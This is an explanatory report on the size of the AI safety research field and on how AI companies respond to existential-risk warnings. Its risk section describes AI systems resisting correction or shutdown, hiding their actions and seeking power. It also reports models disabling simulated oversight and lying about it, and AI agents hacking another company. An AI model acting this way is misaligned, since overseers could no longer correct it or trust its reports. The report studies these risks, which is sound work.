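# How many researchers work on AI alignment, and how AI developers respond to existential-risk warnings

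## What do "alignment researcher", "AI developer" and "existential risk" mean?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, by one estimate. Much of the public interest in the field comes from a warning that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently cripple it. The companies that build the most capable systems have heard this warning for years from academics, campaigners and their own employees. Some of their leaders reject it, while others accept it but keep building these systems. Several companies have made promises about the risk, and in 2026 some paused part of their work.

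### Alignment, safety and who counts

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) acknowledges that alignment has no universally accepted definition. Most definitions refer to human intentions but differ on which intentions count. A system might follow a user's direct orders, the wish behind them, or the preferences that the user's behaviour reveals, and these differ whenever someone asks for a thing she does not really want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A system is misaligned if its propensity is to use them in ways that conflict with those intentions, values or norms.

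*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Under this definition, an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully does alignment work, though her employer would want a more obedient product even if nobody feared extinction. A stricter definition would count only people who study whether such methods will still work on systems more capable than their supervisors.

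AI safety includes alignment, evaluation, interpretability, misuse prevention and governance. Evaluation means testing what a system can do and what it tends to do. Interpretability means studying a model's inner workings to find out why it produces a given output. Technical AI safety is research and engineering on AI systems themselves, while non-technical AI safety is policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy work on the risks of advanced AI.

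The line between technical safety research and policy research is blurred in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers technical work and excludes policy research, yet its agenda includes shared reporting of AI incidents and screening of commercial DNA orders, which might be counted as either. It describes safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Research that aims to make systems more capable is called capabilities research. It too overlaps with safety research, since a more reliable system is also more useful.

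Different definitions and units can give different correct counts of the same people. Suppose an interpretability researcher works full time at an AI company, a policy analyst works full time at a think tank devoted to the risks of AI, and a computer science professor spends a fifth of her time on robustness, which is a system's ability to behave correctly in unfamiliar conditions or when somebody is trying to make it fail. The headcount is 3. Estimates of the field's size often use the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time staff count as one. The three people come to 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 FTE. Excluding the policy analyst, who does no technical work, leaves 1.2. Counting only staff at organisations that exist for the sake of AI safety gives 1, the analyst. Counting only alignment researchers in the strict sense might give 0, because the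 company researcher may be using interpretability to find ordinary faults in a product.

"AI developer" also has a wide and a narrow use, both referring to organisations rather than individual programmers. Bengio and colleagues apply it to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which would include a hospital that adjusts a model to its own records. Warnings about extinction are aimed mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others.

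### The argument for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing in their goals line by line, and training can produce goals that differ from the intended ones. Those who warn of existential risk from AI argue that a capable system with such a goal would have a reason to resist correction, even without malice or consciousness, because it could not reach the goal if its operators switched it off or retrained it. For the same reason, it might conceal what it was doing and gather money, computing power and influence, which are useful for almost any goal. If it were far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, they might notice too late or be unable to stop it. Some researchers infer that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and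 that such a system could kill everyone, either to remove an obstacle or as a side effect of something else.

The strongest warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They often also involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. The concern is that new models would follow one another so quickly that people would have little time to find and correct an unintended goal.

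The best-documented part is how a goal goes wrong in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate. The feedback was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted, which specialists call goal misspecification. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had drawn the wrong general lesson from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Neither experiment involved a dangerous system or provides evidence about the later steps.

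Those later steps are easiest to see in the version that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and able to act on plans of their own.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
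3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each of the six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%, since all six must hold. Someone who gives every premise 90% ends at 53%, while someone who gives every premise 60% ends just under 5%, so moderate differences on each premise produce an elevenfold difference in the result. This partly explains why informed people quote such different odds, and it is a reason not to read the odds as measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern deep learning, called a 10% chance of extinction within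 a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while saying that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Philosophers have criticised the fourth premise most. It is usually supported by instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for very many different goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes that a system will pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Most people would find a billion dollars useful but do not organise their lives around getting it. How reassuring this is depends on whether training tends to produce systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, which nobody yet knows.

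*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into three steps: misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. The evidence gets weaker with each step. Bengio and colleagues report that in laboratory settings, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The following summer, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This happened outside a simulation,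 but it was not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. There can be no direct evidence in advance for the last step, from power-seeking to catastrophe. Experts who reject the conclusion argue that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

AI might also contribute to a catastrophe through human misuse. Many AI researchers see the danger in people using AI to wipe out their adversaries, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI safety, said in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that he thinks human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two. Alignment in the sense of obedience to the user would not prevent misuse, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a terrorist. This is one reason people who worry about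 extinction work on misuse and policy as well as alignment.

### Who gives the warning and who receives it

Academic researchers such as Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, have the most freedom to speak but no direct say over what a company builds. The same is largely true of independent specialists such as Paul Christiano, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

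Employees of AI companies know the systems firsthand and work under people who can overrule them. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but this was his own account of his colleagues' views, not a survey. He had worked on pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model, which is ordinarily capabilities research. A count of safety researchers would therefore exclude him, though his warning drew the most attention that month.

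Company leaders are the main recipients of existential-risk warnings, because they decide what to train, what to release and how many safety researchers to hire. Governments receive the warnings too, usually as requests for regulation. Some company leaders also give such warnings themselves. The heads of top American AI companies signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other chief executives called for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Evidence of what an employee believes, what a chief executive says or what a company does is only weak evidence of the other two.

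### Dismissal, engagement and commitment

Dismissal means denying the risk or setting it aside. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, denies it. According to CityNews, he told reporters that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and called them sci-fi. A milder response is to set the risk aside, accepting that extinction is possible but holding that job losses or discriminatory software deserve attention first. Calling a response "dismissal" does not imply that the person is right or wrong.

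Engagement means that a developer acknowledges the risk and studies it. Bengio and colleagues find that most leading developers now test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control. The 2023 statement is a weaker form of engagement because it did not commit its signatories to any action.

A commitment is a promise that an outsider can check. "We will not release a model that passes this test until we have put that safeguard in place" is a commitment if the company publishes enough for others to see whether it kept its word. "We will proceed with care" is too vague to count, because no conduct would clearly break it. Companies usually make commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when its models reach them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A company can withdraw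 a commitment. Prothom Alo reports that in 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Outsiders could see the change because the pledge had been in writing.

### Why the number of researchers enters the argument

People often treat the number of safety researchers as evidence of how seriously developers take the warnings, because employing researchers costs money and uses people who could have worked on capabilities, whereas a statement of concern costs little. Casper and Mindermann write that investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts, and critics of the companies see such a gap as a sign that their engagement with the warnings is mostly talk.

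The number of alignment researchers is weak evidence of how AI developers respond to existential-risk warnings. A worldwide total includes people at universities, charities and government institutes, whose salaries depend on the priorities of those employers. Of the three imaginary people above, only the interpretability researcher is evidence of a developer's own spending. A single company's headcount is also ambiguous, because a developer that dismisses extinction may employ many safety staff to keep its products reliable, while one that fears extinction may employ few because it cannot find people with the right skills. A headcount also doesn't show whether those researchers can delay a release. But staffing does affect how a developer can respond, since a company that promises to test each model for dangerous abilities needs enough people to run the tests.

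## How many people work at AI safety organisations?

The figure of about 1,100 full-time workers comes from Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field twice in posts on online forums used by AI safety researchers. In September 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work. By September 2025 his estimates had risen to about 600 and 500. He counted people at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety, so he probably missed university laboratories that study the subject under another name. Neither post was peer-reviewed, but McAleese published nearly all the entries, so readers can redo the sums.

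### The count of 2022

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes the safety of self-driving cars and most work on biased software. McAleese counted engineers and analysts as researchers, as well as scientists. He listed the organisations he knew of, estimated how many people at each worked full time on safety, and added up the estimates. He most trusted web pages on which an organisation names its researchers, followed by answers from people who worked there, the number of different authors on its safety publications, and LinkedIn's data on employees.

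Each entry had a range and a confidence label. The estimate for Anthropic, for example, was 15 people, with a range of 5 to 40 and low confidence. The technical entries added up to 277 people and the non-technical ones to 86, for a total of 363. McAleese rounded these figures to 300, 100 and 400, which raised the total estimate by about 10%.

His range for the technical total was 99 to 558, which he got by adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds. That method makes sense only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The right range is probably between these two, because a mistaken idea of what counts as safety work would bias many of the estimates in the same direction.

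The largest technical entry was "other", where McAleese put 80 people, 29% of the total. He had started with a figure for authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, pointed out that this counted many of the leading authors there twice, because they worked at organisations already on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and kept about 80 who did not work at any of the other organisations. They included independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers.

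Another commenter, Mauricio, thought about 55 was a better figure for non-technical researchers. Some policy institutes on the list covered many subjects and had only a few staff working on advanced AI. McAleese removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and lowered his figures for several others. He kept the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, at 10, although Mauricio had heard the number was well below that. McAleese considered the non-technical count less accurate than the technical one, partly because it is harder to define.

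His technical figure was higher than the earlier ones he found, which ran from about 50 people in 2020 to between 100 and 200 in 2022, but he wrote that 100 was the better order-of-magnitude estimate. A few months later 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, arrived at nearly the same total. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* puts the number working directly on the problem at around 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of them in technical research. Including people in complementary roles would triple the total by adding around 800, though 80,000 Hours considers that figure highly uncertain.

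### The count of September 2025

McAleese made new lists of technical and non-technical organisations for his second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). When a reader asked where the numbers came from, he replied that he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published output, and that the final estimate was "an intuitive guess based on this information". He gave no ranges this time. The table below shows the largest entries beside his 2022 figures.

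| Organisation | Main work, as McAleese classed it | FTEs, 2022 | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models | no entry | 50 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | 15 | 40 |
| METR | Testing models | no entry | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Miscellaneous technical research | 20 | 30 |
| Apart Research | Miscellaneous technical research | 4 | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | no entry | 29 |
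| **Non-technical** | | | |
| European AI Office | Governance | no entry | 50 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Governance | 10 | 40 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Governance | no entry | 25 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Research | 4 | 25 |

The six technical organisations in the table account for 35% of the technical total. Most of the others are small, typically university groups or young non-profits with 2 to 10 people. Miscounting one of these by a few people would hardly affect the total, but an error in the figure for a large AI company could change it substantially.

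The company entries are also among the least certain. One reader was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese said he had worked from research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this could miss many staff who sometimes work on safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* uses a wider definition and gives 119 safety staff at Anthropic in 2026, which Anthropic said was still too low.

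McAleese's text gives 629 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, of which 604 FTEs at 67 organisations were still active, but the last line of his table gives a total of 645. The 69 rows above it add up to 629. A reader had noticed that the list included Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and McAleese promised to delete the duplicate. He probably corrected the rows without updating the total. The figure of 604 excludes three groups that he marked as closed in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical programme (10 FTEs), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (10) and an alignment group at New York University (5).

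The non-technical figures differ by less. The text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, while the printed table gives 489 at 45. Either the table omits four organisations with 11 FTEs between them, or the text is wrong. The exact active figures total 1,104 FTEs using the text or 1,093 using the tables. Both round to 1,100, and the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the individual guesses.

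### Where the increase came from

McAleese's technical figure rose by 327 between the two counts and his non-technical figure by 403. Part of the increase came from growth in the field and part from the list becoming more complete. Comparing the entries in the two counts, using the starting dates McAleese gave, separates these effects.

| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 2022 | 277 | 86 |
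| Organisations that started in 2023 or later | +238 | +195 |
| Older organisations with no entry in 2022 | +143 | +128 |
| Change at organisations in both counts | +56 | +90 |
| Organisations that closed or left the list | −30 | 0 |
| "Other" category, absent in 2025 | −80 | −10 |
| Count of 2025 | 604 | 489 |

New organisations account for most of the real growth. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office, METR and Goodfire all date from 2023 or 2024 in McAleese's tables, and together they have 185 FTEs, counting both halves of the British institute. The technical organisations that appear in both counts grew much more slowly, from 167 to 223 FTEs in three years. Two of the best-known entries shrank, OpenAI from 20 to 15 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley from 25 to 10, but the figures are rough guesses and either fall could easily come from a change in McAleese's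 judgement.

The older organisations in the third row include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which all existed in 2022 and together add 48 non-technical FTEs to the later count. These three work on many questions about AI and society besides existential risk. Including them is reasonable, but the totals of 86 and 489 don't measure the same thing. Comparing them directly would suggest that the policy side of the field grew by 78% a year. If the first count had also included the 128 FTEs at older organisations, growth would have been about 32% a year, close to McAleese's own figure of about 30% for non-technical growth.

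He also found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022, and over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, so the rise includes both people new to the field and people who relabelled their existing work.

The 2025 count has no real counterpart to the "other" category, which held 80 people in 2022. McAleese listed two individuals by name, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and 20 people at MATS. Some of the 80 may since have joined organisations on the list, but the count no longer includes independent researchers and students outside the named groups. The rest of the field more than doubled over the same period. If there were still 80 people in the missing group, the technical total for 2025 would be 684.

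### How fast is the field growing?

McAleese's two posts contain two growth rates for technical AI safety, 28% and 21% a year, and the counts themselves imply others.

The 28% comes from the 2022 post. McAleese knew when each organisation started and its size at the time of the post, but not its size in the years between, so he assumed that each had grown in a straight line from zero. He added up the estimates for each year and fitted an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, to the totals. Extended to 2025, the curve gave 484 FTEs, 20% below the 604 he counted.

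The curve fell short mainly because it started too low. Growth of 28% a year multiplies a figure by about 2.1 over three years (1.28³), so a curve that reaches 484 in 2025 must pass through about 231 in 2022. McAleese had counted 277. The curve appears to have been based on an earlier draft of the list, which had 50 Alignment Forum authors instead of 80 and added up to only 237. The same growth rate starting from 277 would have given 581, within 4% of the later count.

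The 21% comes from a curve that McAleese fitted to the 2025 data, and it is lower than the two counts suggest. The annual growth rate between two counts three years apart is the cube root of their ratio, minus one:

(604 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26, or 26% a year.

With the unrounded 277 in place of 300, it is 30%.

The gap comes largely from a change in how McAleese estimated past headcounts. In 2025 he stopped assuming straight-line growth and instead assumed that each organisation had always had its present headcount. Under the old assumption, a group that started in 2015 and has 10 staff in 2025 would have added about one person a year. The new assumption gives it 10 staff in every year from 2015, so the field grows in this model only when a new organisation opens.

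This assumption makes the headcount for the early years far too high. For example, all 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs appear in 2010, the year the company began. McAleese's table yields 56 technical FTEs for 2015, but a commenter who was in the field at the time would have guessed at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth from 56 to 604 in ten years is 27% a year, while growth from 30 to 604 is 35%. The same assumption produces 386 FTEs for 2022, compared with the 277 McAleese counted that year, although some of the difference comes from older groups he discovered later. Growth from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. Overcounting the earlier years makes growth look slower, so the fitted 21% is probably too low as a measure of recent growth.

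The 26% annual growth figure is also imprecise because the lists changed between counts. If the "other" category had been included in both counts at 80, growth would have been 35% a year. Removing it from the 2022 count would give 45%. Neither figure is adjusted for the older groups that were added to the list late, which make growth look faster than it was. The two counts support only a rough range of perhaps 20% to 35% a year.

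### How many people did the count miss?

A commenter on the 2025 post noticed that McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years. In the 2022 post he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in the 2025 post he put the number for that year at more than 100. The commenter suggested that each time McAleese updates his list, he finds people he had missed who have been working in the field for years. If that pattern continued, a future revision would raise the 2025 figure too. The commenter estimated that McAleese was undercounting by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

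McAleese gave two possible reasons for the revisions: the longer list of organisations and the new assumption about past headcounts. Only the longer list is evidence that the earlier count missed people. Of the ten groups in the 2025 table that already existed in 2016, eight were on the 2022 list, and the other two account for 4 of the 108 FTEs. Nearly all of the 2016 revision that the commenter noticed therefore comes from the assumption that headcounts stayed flat.

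The figures for 2022 are better evidence. The 2025 list has 143 technical FTEs at older groups that the first count didn't list. Some of those people were probably in its "other" category, which included MATS participants. If that category covered 80 of them, McAleese still missed about 63, or 23% of his total. Raising 604 by the same 23% and adding 80 people outside any listed organisation gives about 820, which is 36% above the published figure. This is below the commenter's range but could still be too low, because some groups active in 2022 may still have been unknown in 2025, and neither list counts company staff who divide their time.

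An estimate for today depends more on the size of the undercount than on the growth rate. The table below carries the 604 technical FTEs forward 15 months, from September 2025 to the end of 2026. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because either rate may not have held.

| Annual growth | No undercount | 50% undercount | 100% undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 770 | 1,150 | 1,530 |
| 26% | 810 | 1,210 | 1,610 |

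The higher growth rate adds about 40 people to the first column, while accepting the lower end of the commenter's range adds about 400. For non-technical work, 500 FTEs growing at 30% a year would become about 690, bringing the whole field to about 1,500 before correcting for missing people.

In a 2022 post, McAleese predicted that there would be 1,000 technical AI safety researchers by 2028, but in another passage he gave the date as 2030. Based on his later figures, the number would reach 1,000 in about May 2028 if it grew by 21% a year, or towards the end of 2027 if it grew by 26%. If the commenter is right about the undercount, there were already 1,000 researchers, or nearly that many, by the time of the 2025 count.

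### Newer figures and the MATS census

80,000 Hours has since published two higher figures. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". Control means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The estimate is well above McAleese's 604 even though alignment and control is a narrower category than technical AI safety, which suggests a substantial undercount or fast growth since 2025. However, it is a round number in a careers guide and may not rest on a fresh count. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a figure of "only a few thousand people" for those working on the most important challenges from AI, a much wider category that includes the danger of a small group using AI to seize power.

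A contractor hired by MATS carried out a more thorough count in the spring of 2026, trying to find every organisation doing AI safety work of any kind, including research, policy and training, and to establish its headcount and annual spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the work but not the results, which MATS was expected to publish in a formal report later that year and does not appear to have released by early October. Like McAleese's counts, the census relied almost entirely on public information, so it will probably have some of the same gaps. It also describes the field just before what the contractor called an "incoming flood" of funding, so parts of it may be out of date when it is published.

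The notes contain no totals, but a few of their details can be compared with McAleese's table. He gave the China AI Safety and Development Association 10 FTEs. According to the contractor, it has no staff and almost no budget, because it is a network through which Chinese experts and institutes speak abroad and advise their government. If those experts also appear under their own institutes, McAleese counted them twice. His printed table also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group that had 34 employees in spring 2026, which would make it one of the largest non-technical organisations.

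Safe Superintelligence, a company started by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is harder to classify because outsiders cannot tell whether its staff do safety research, capabilities research or both. The contractor estimated that it had 50 employees. Its entire public output appeared to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applications. Counting all 50 employees as safety researchers would tie the company with the UK AI Security Institute at the top of the technical list. McAleese does not list the company.

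Double counting was hard to avoid even with a complete list of organisations. The contractor working on the census found one man in senior positions at four of them, and learned that he had funded many safety organisations, which often led to leadership or advisory roles. Several other names recurred for the same reason. Adding up team pages would count each of these people several times. It could also miss contractors, who may not be listed on any team page. The census contractor, for example, spent weeks on the project but, by their own account, does not appear anywhere in the field it measures.

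Money can also be counted twice. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps the grant-maker Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers. The same dollar could appear in both its budget and the budget of the group that spends it. Some of its projects concern existential risks unrelated to AI, so only part of its budget belongs in the total.

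Other organisations should also be counted only in part. Non-Trivial, which gives young people mentoring and scholarships for research on major world problems, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its funding and effort to those working on AI risk. The contractor thought it strange to count a fifth of a scholarship programme as part of the AI safety field, but leaving it out would ignore people who do work on the problem. Many other groups have websites that were set up and then abandoned. These can be hard to tell from the sites of small groups that work quietly, and the contractor had heard that one apparently dormant group might still be active.

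The contractor expects partial cases to become more common as organisations with broader purposes take up AI safety. A larger share of any future total will then depend on estimates of how groups divide their time, so two careful counts of the same organisations could differ by hundreds of FTEs.

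## Why do other ways of counting give different numbers?

A count based on a list of organisations includes only people whose employer is on the list. Other estimates start from research papers, online profiles, training programmes or job advertisements, and each of these sources covers a different group. A computer science professor who writes one paper a year on chatbot safety appears in a count of papers but not in McAleese's total of about 1,100 full-time workers. A civil servant who drafts AI policy and publishes nothing may appear in neither.

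### Research papers

The broadest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety* counts 31,270 articles from 2017 to 2022, also 2%. The yearly number of safety articles quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but AI research as a whole also grew. The two periods also overlap by five years, so comparing them would barely reveal a recent rise in the share.

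ETO had to write its own definition because no journal or standard category defines the field. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes AI safety research as work that helps AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes articles on how to stop a credit-scoring system from discriminating and how to keep a self-driving car from killing people. McAleese leaves out self-driving cars and most work on biased software. ETO, however, seldom counts public policy research, which is much of what McAleese's non-technical workers produce.

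No team could read that many articles, so ETO trained a classifier. Staff labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as checking for certain keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it flagged were about safety. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes flags the wrong articles and that the figures are estimates. The figures also omit articles published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish.

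Most of the people who wrote these articles cannot be on McAleese's list. If output grew at a steady rate, about 13,600 of the 45,000 articles date from 2023. McAleese estimates that there were roughly 400 technical researchers that year, so they would have had to write an average of 34 articles each to produce them all. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles in ETO's data, and most AI researchers at those institutions work on other things.

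A newer and narrower study, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year.

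This study puts fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate classes, so its total leaves out much of what ETO counts as safety. That is why its share for 2019 is so far below ETO's 2%. Its share for 2026 is higher than ETO's because the study covers later years and because these conferences are not typical of AI research as a whole. Neither percentage is wrong, but the 2% figure only covers research up to 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences.

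The study also searched the text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that raises the share to only about 17%. Some of the linked papers are by university researchers whose only link is a grant, so the share written by staff of safety organisations is lower still.

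This is better evidence of an undercount than the reader's guess that McAleese was missing a third to a half of the field. It leaves 804 papers in 2026 with no detected link to a safety organisation. Those papers represent about 400 FTE if each took six months of one person's full-time work, and about 800 if each took a year. Either figure would be a large addition to McAleese's 604 technical FTEs, though some of the authors probably belong to university groups that he had already listed.

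However, conference papers are a poor guide to what the dedicated organisations do. Interpretability and alignment training make up nearly half of the safety papers, while control has 9 papers in eight years. Much safety work appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts, so counting accepted papers understates the specialists' share of the field. The study also doesn't measure how much a paper matters for existential risk, because language models judged this badly and people disagreed about it.

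Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried the same approach on the companies' own publications. A language model judged from the titles whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind but fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. One reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts. Another objected that AI companies often publish safety work but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety will usually make up a larger share of a company's publications than of its research. Finke had doubted from the start that the count measured the companies' real priorities, and these two objections are good reasons not to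 use it to rank the companies.

### Self-descriptions and expert guesses

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. That is growth of about 88% a year, nearly three times the rate McAleese found at non-technical organisations. Some of the difference is probably due to researchers relabelling their existing work.

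The tag also misses people. In 2022 McAleese found that about 8 of the 45 people using the tag worked outside the organisations he had listed, which leaves about 37 inside them. He estimated that those organisations had about 76 non-technical staff, so at least half of these staff did not use the tag. Policy staff who write briefings for legislators have little reason to keep a Google Scholar profile.

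80,000 Hours bases its estimate of a few thousand people on its knowledge of the field. It considers 1,100 probably too low because that analysis covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Its own estimate also includes people working on misuse. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same estimate but warns that not all of these people focus on AI systems that seek power. That is consistent with its separate figure of around 1,000 for alignment and control.

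A reply to a reader on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate of "thousands rather than tens of thousands" working on misalignment alone. According to the reply, 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting, but they remain unpublished. None of these figures comes with a list of who was counted, so outsiders cannot check them or tell whether two figures differ because of the facts or only because of whom they include. They are still useful as a rough upper limit, because people who know the field well would probably notice if it had tens of thousands of members.

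### Trainees and job advertisements

Research fellowships such as MATS are a common way into the field. An April 2026 estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such programmes this year. That is about twice McAleese's total for the whole field, but most of these people do not yet have a research job. A fellow who works full time for three months adds a quarter of an FTE, so 2,250 fellows would add about 560 FTE, or less if their programmes are part-time. Some people also complete more than one fellowship.

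MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If that held for every programme, this year's graduates would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field. McAleese's two counts support growth of only 20 to 35% a year, or about 220 to 385 FTEs on a base of 1,100. The more likely explanation for the gap is that 80% is too high for the typical programme, since MATS is unusually prestigious and many others are short or remote. Some graduates will return to their degrees, and others will struggle to find a post because there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. It may also be that a much larger number now find work in places McAleese does not count.

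Hiring figures have a similar problem, since they measure the posts employers want to fill. LinkedIn announced on 1 October 2026 that demand for AI safety roles had risen by 91% in a year, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The report does not give the number of jobs, so readers cannot work out the field's size from it.

A 91% rise in demand can also come with a much smaller rise in the workforce. If a company with 110 safety staff advertised 10 posts last year and advertises 19 this year, its demand has risen by 90%, but filling all 19 would enlarge its team by only 17%, to 129. LinkedIn's category is also wide, covering technical research, policy and building safeguards into products, so it would include an engineer who maintains the content filter of a shopping assistant. Demand for specialists who install AI systems at customers' premises rose even faster over the same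 year, by 226%.

### Who should count?

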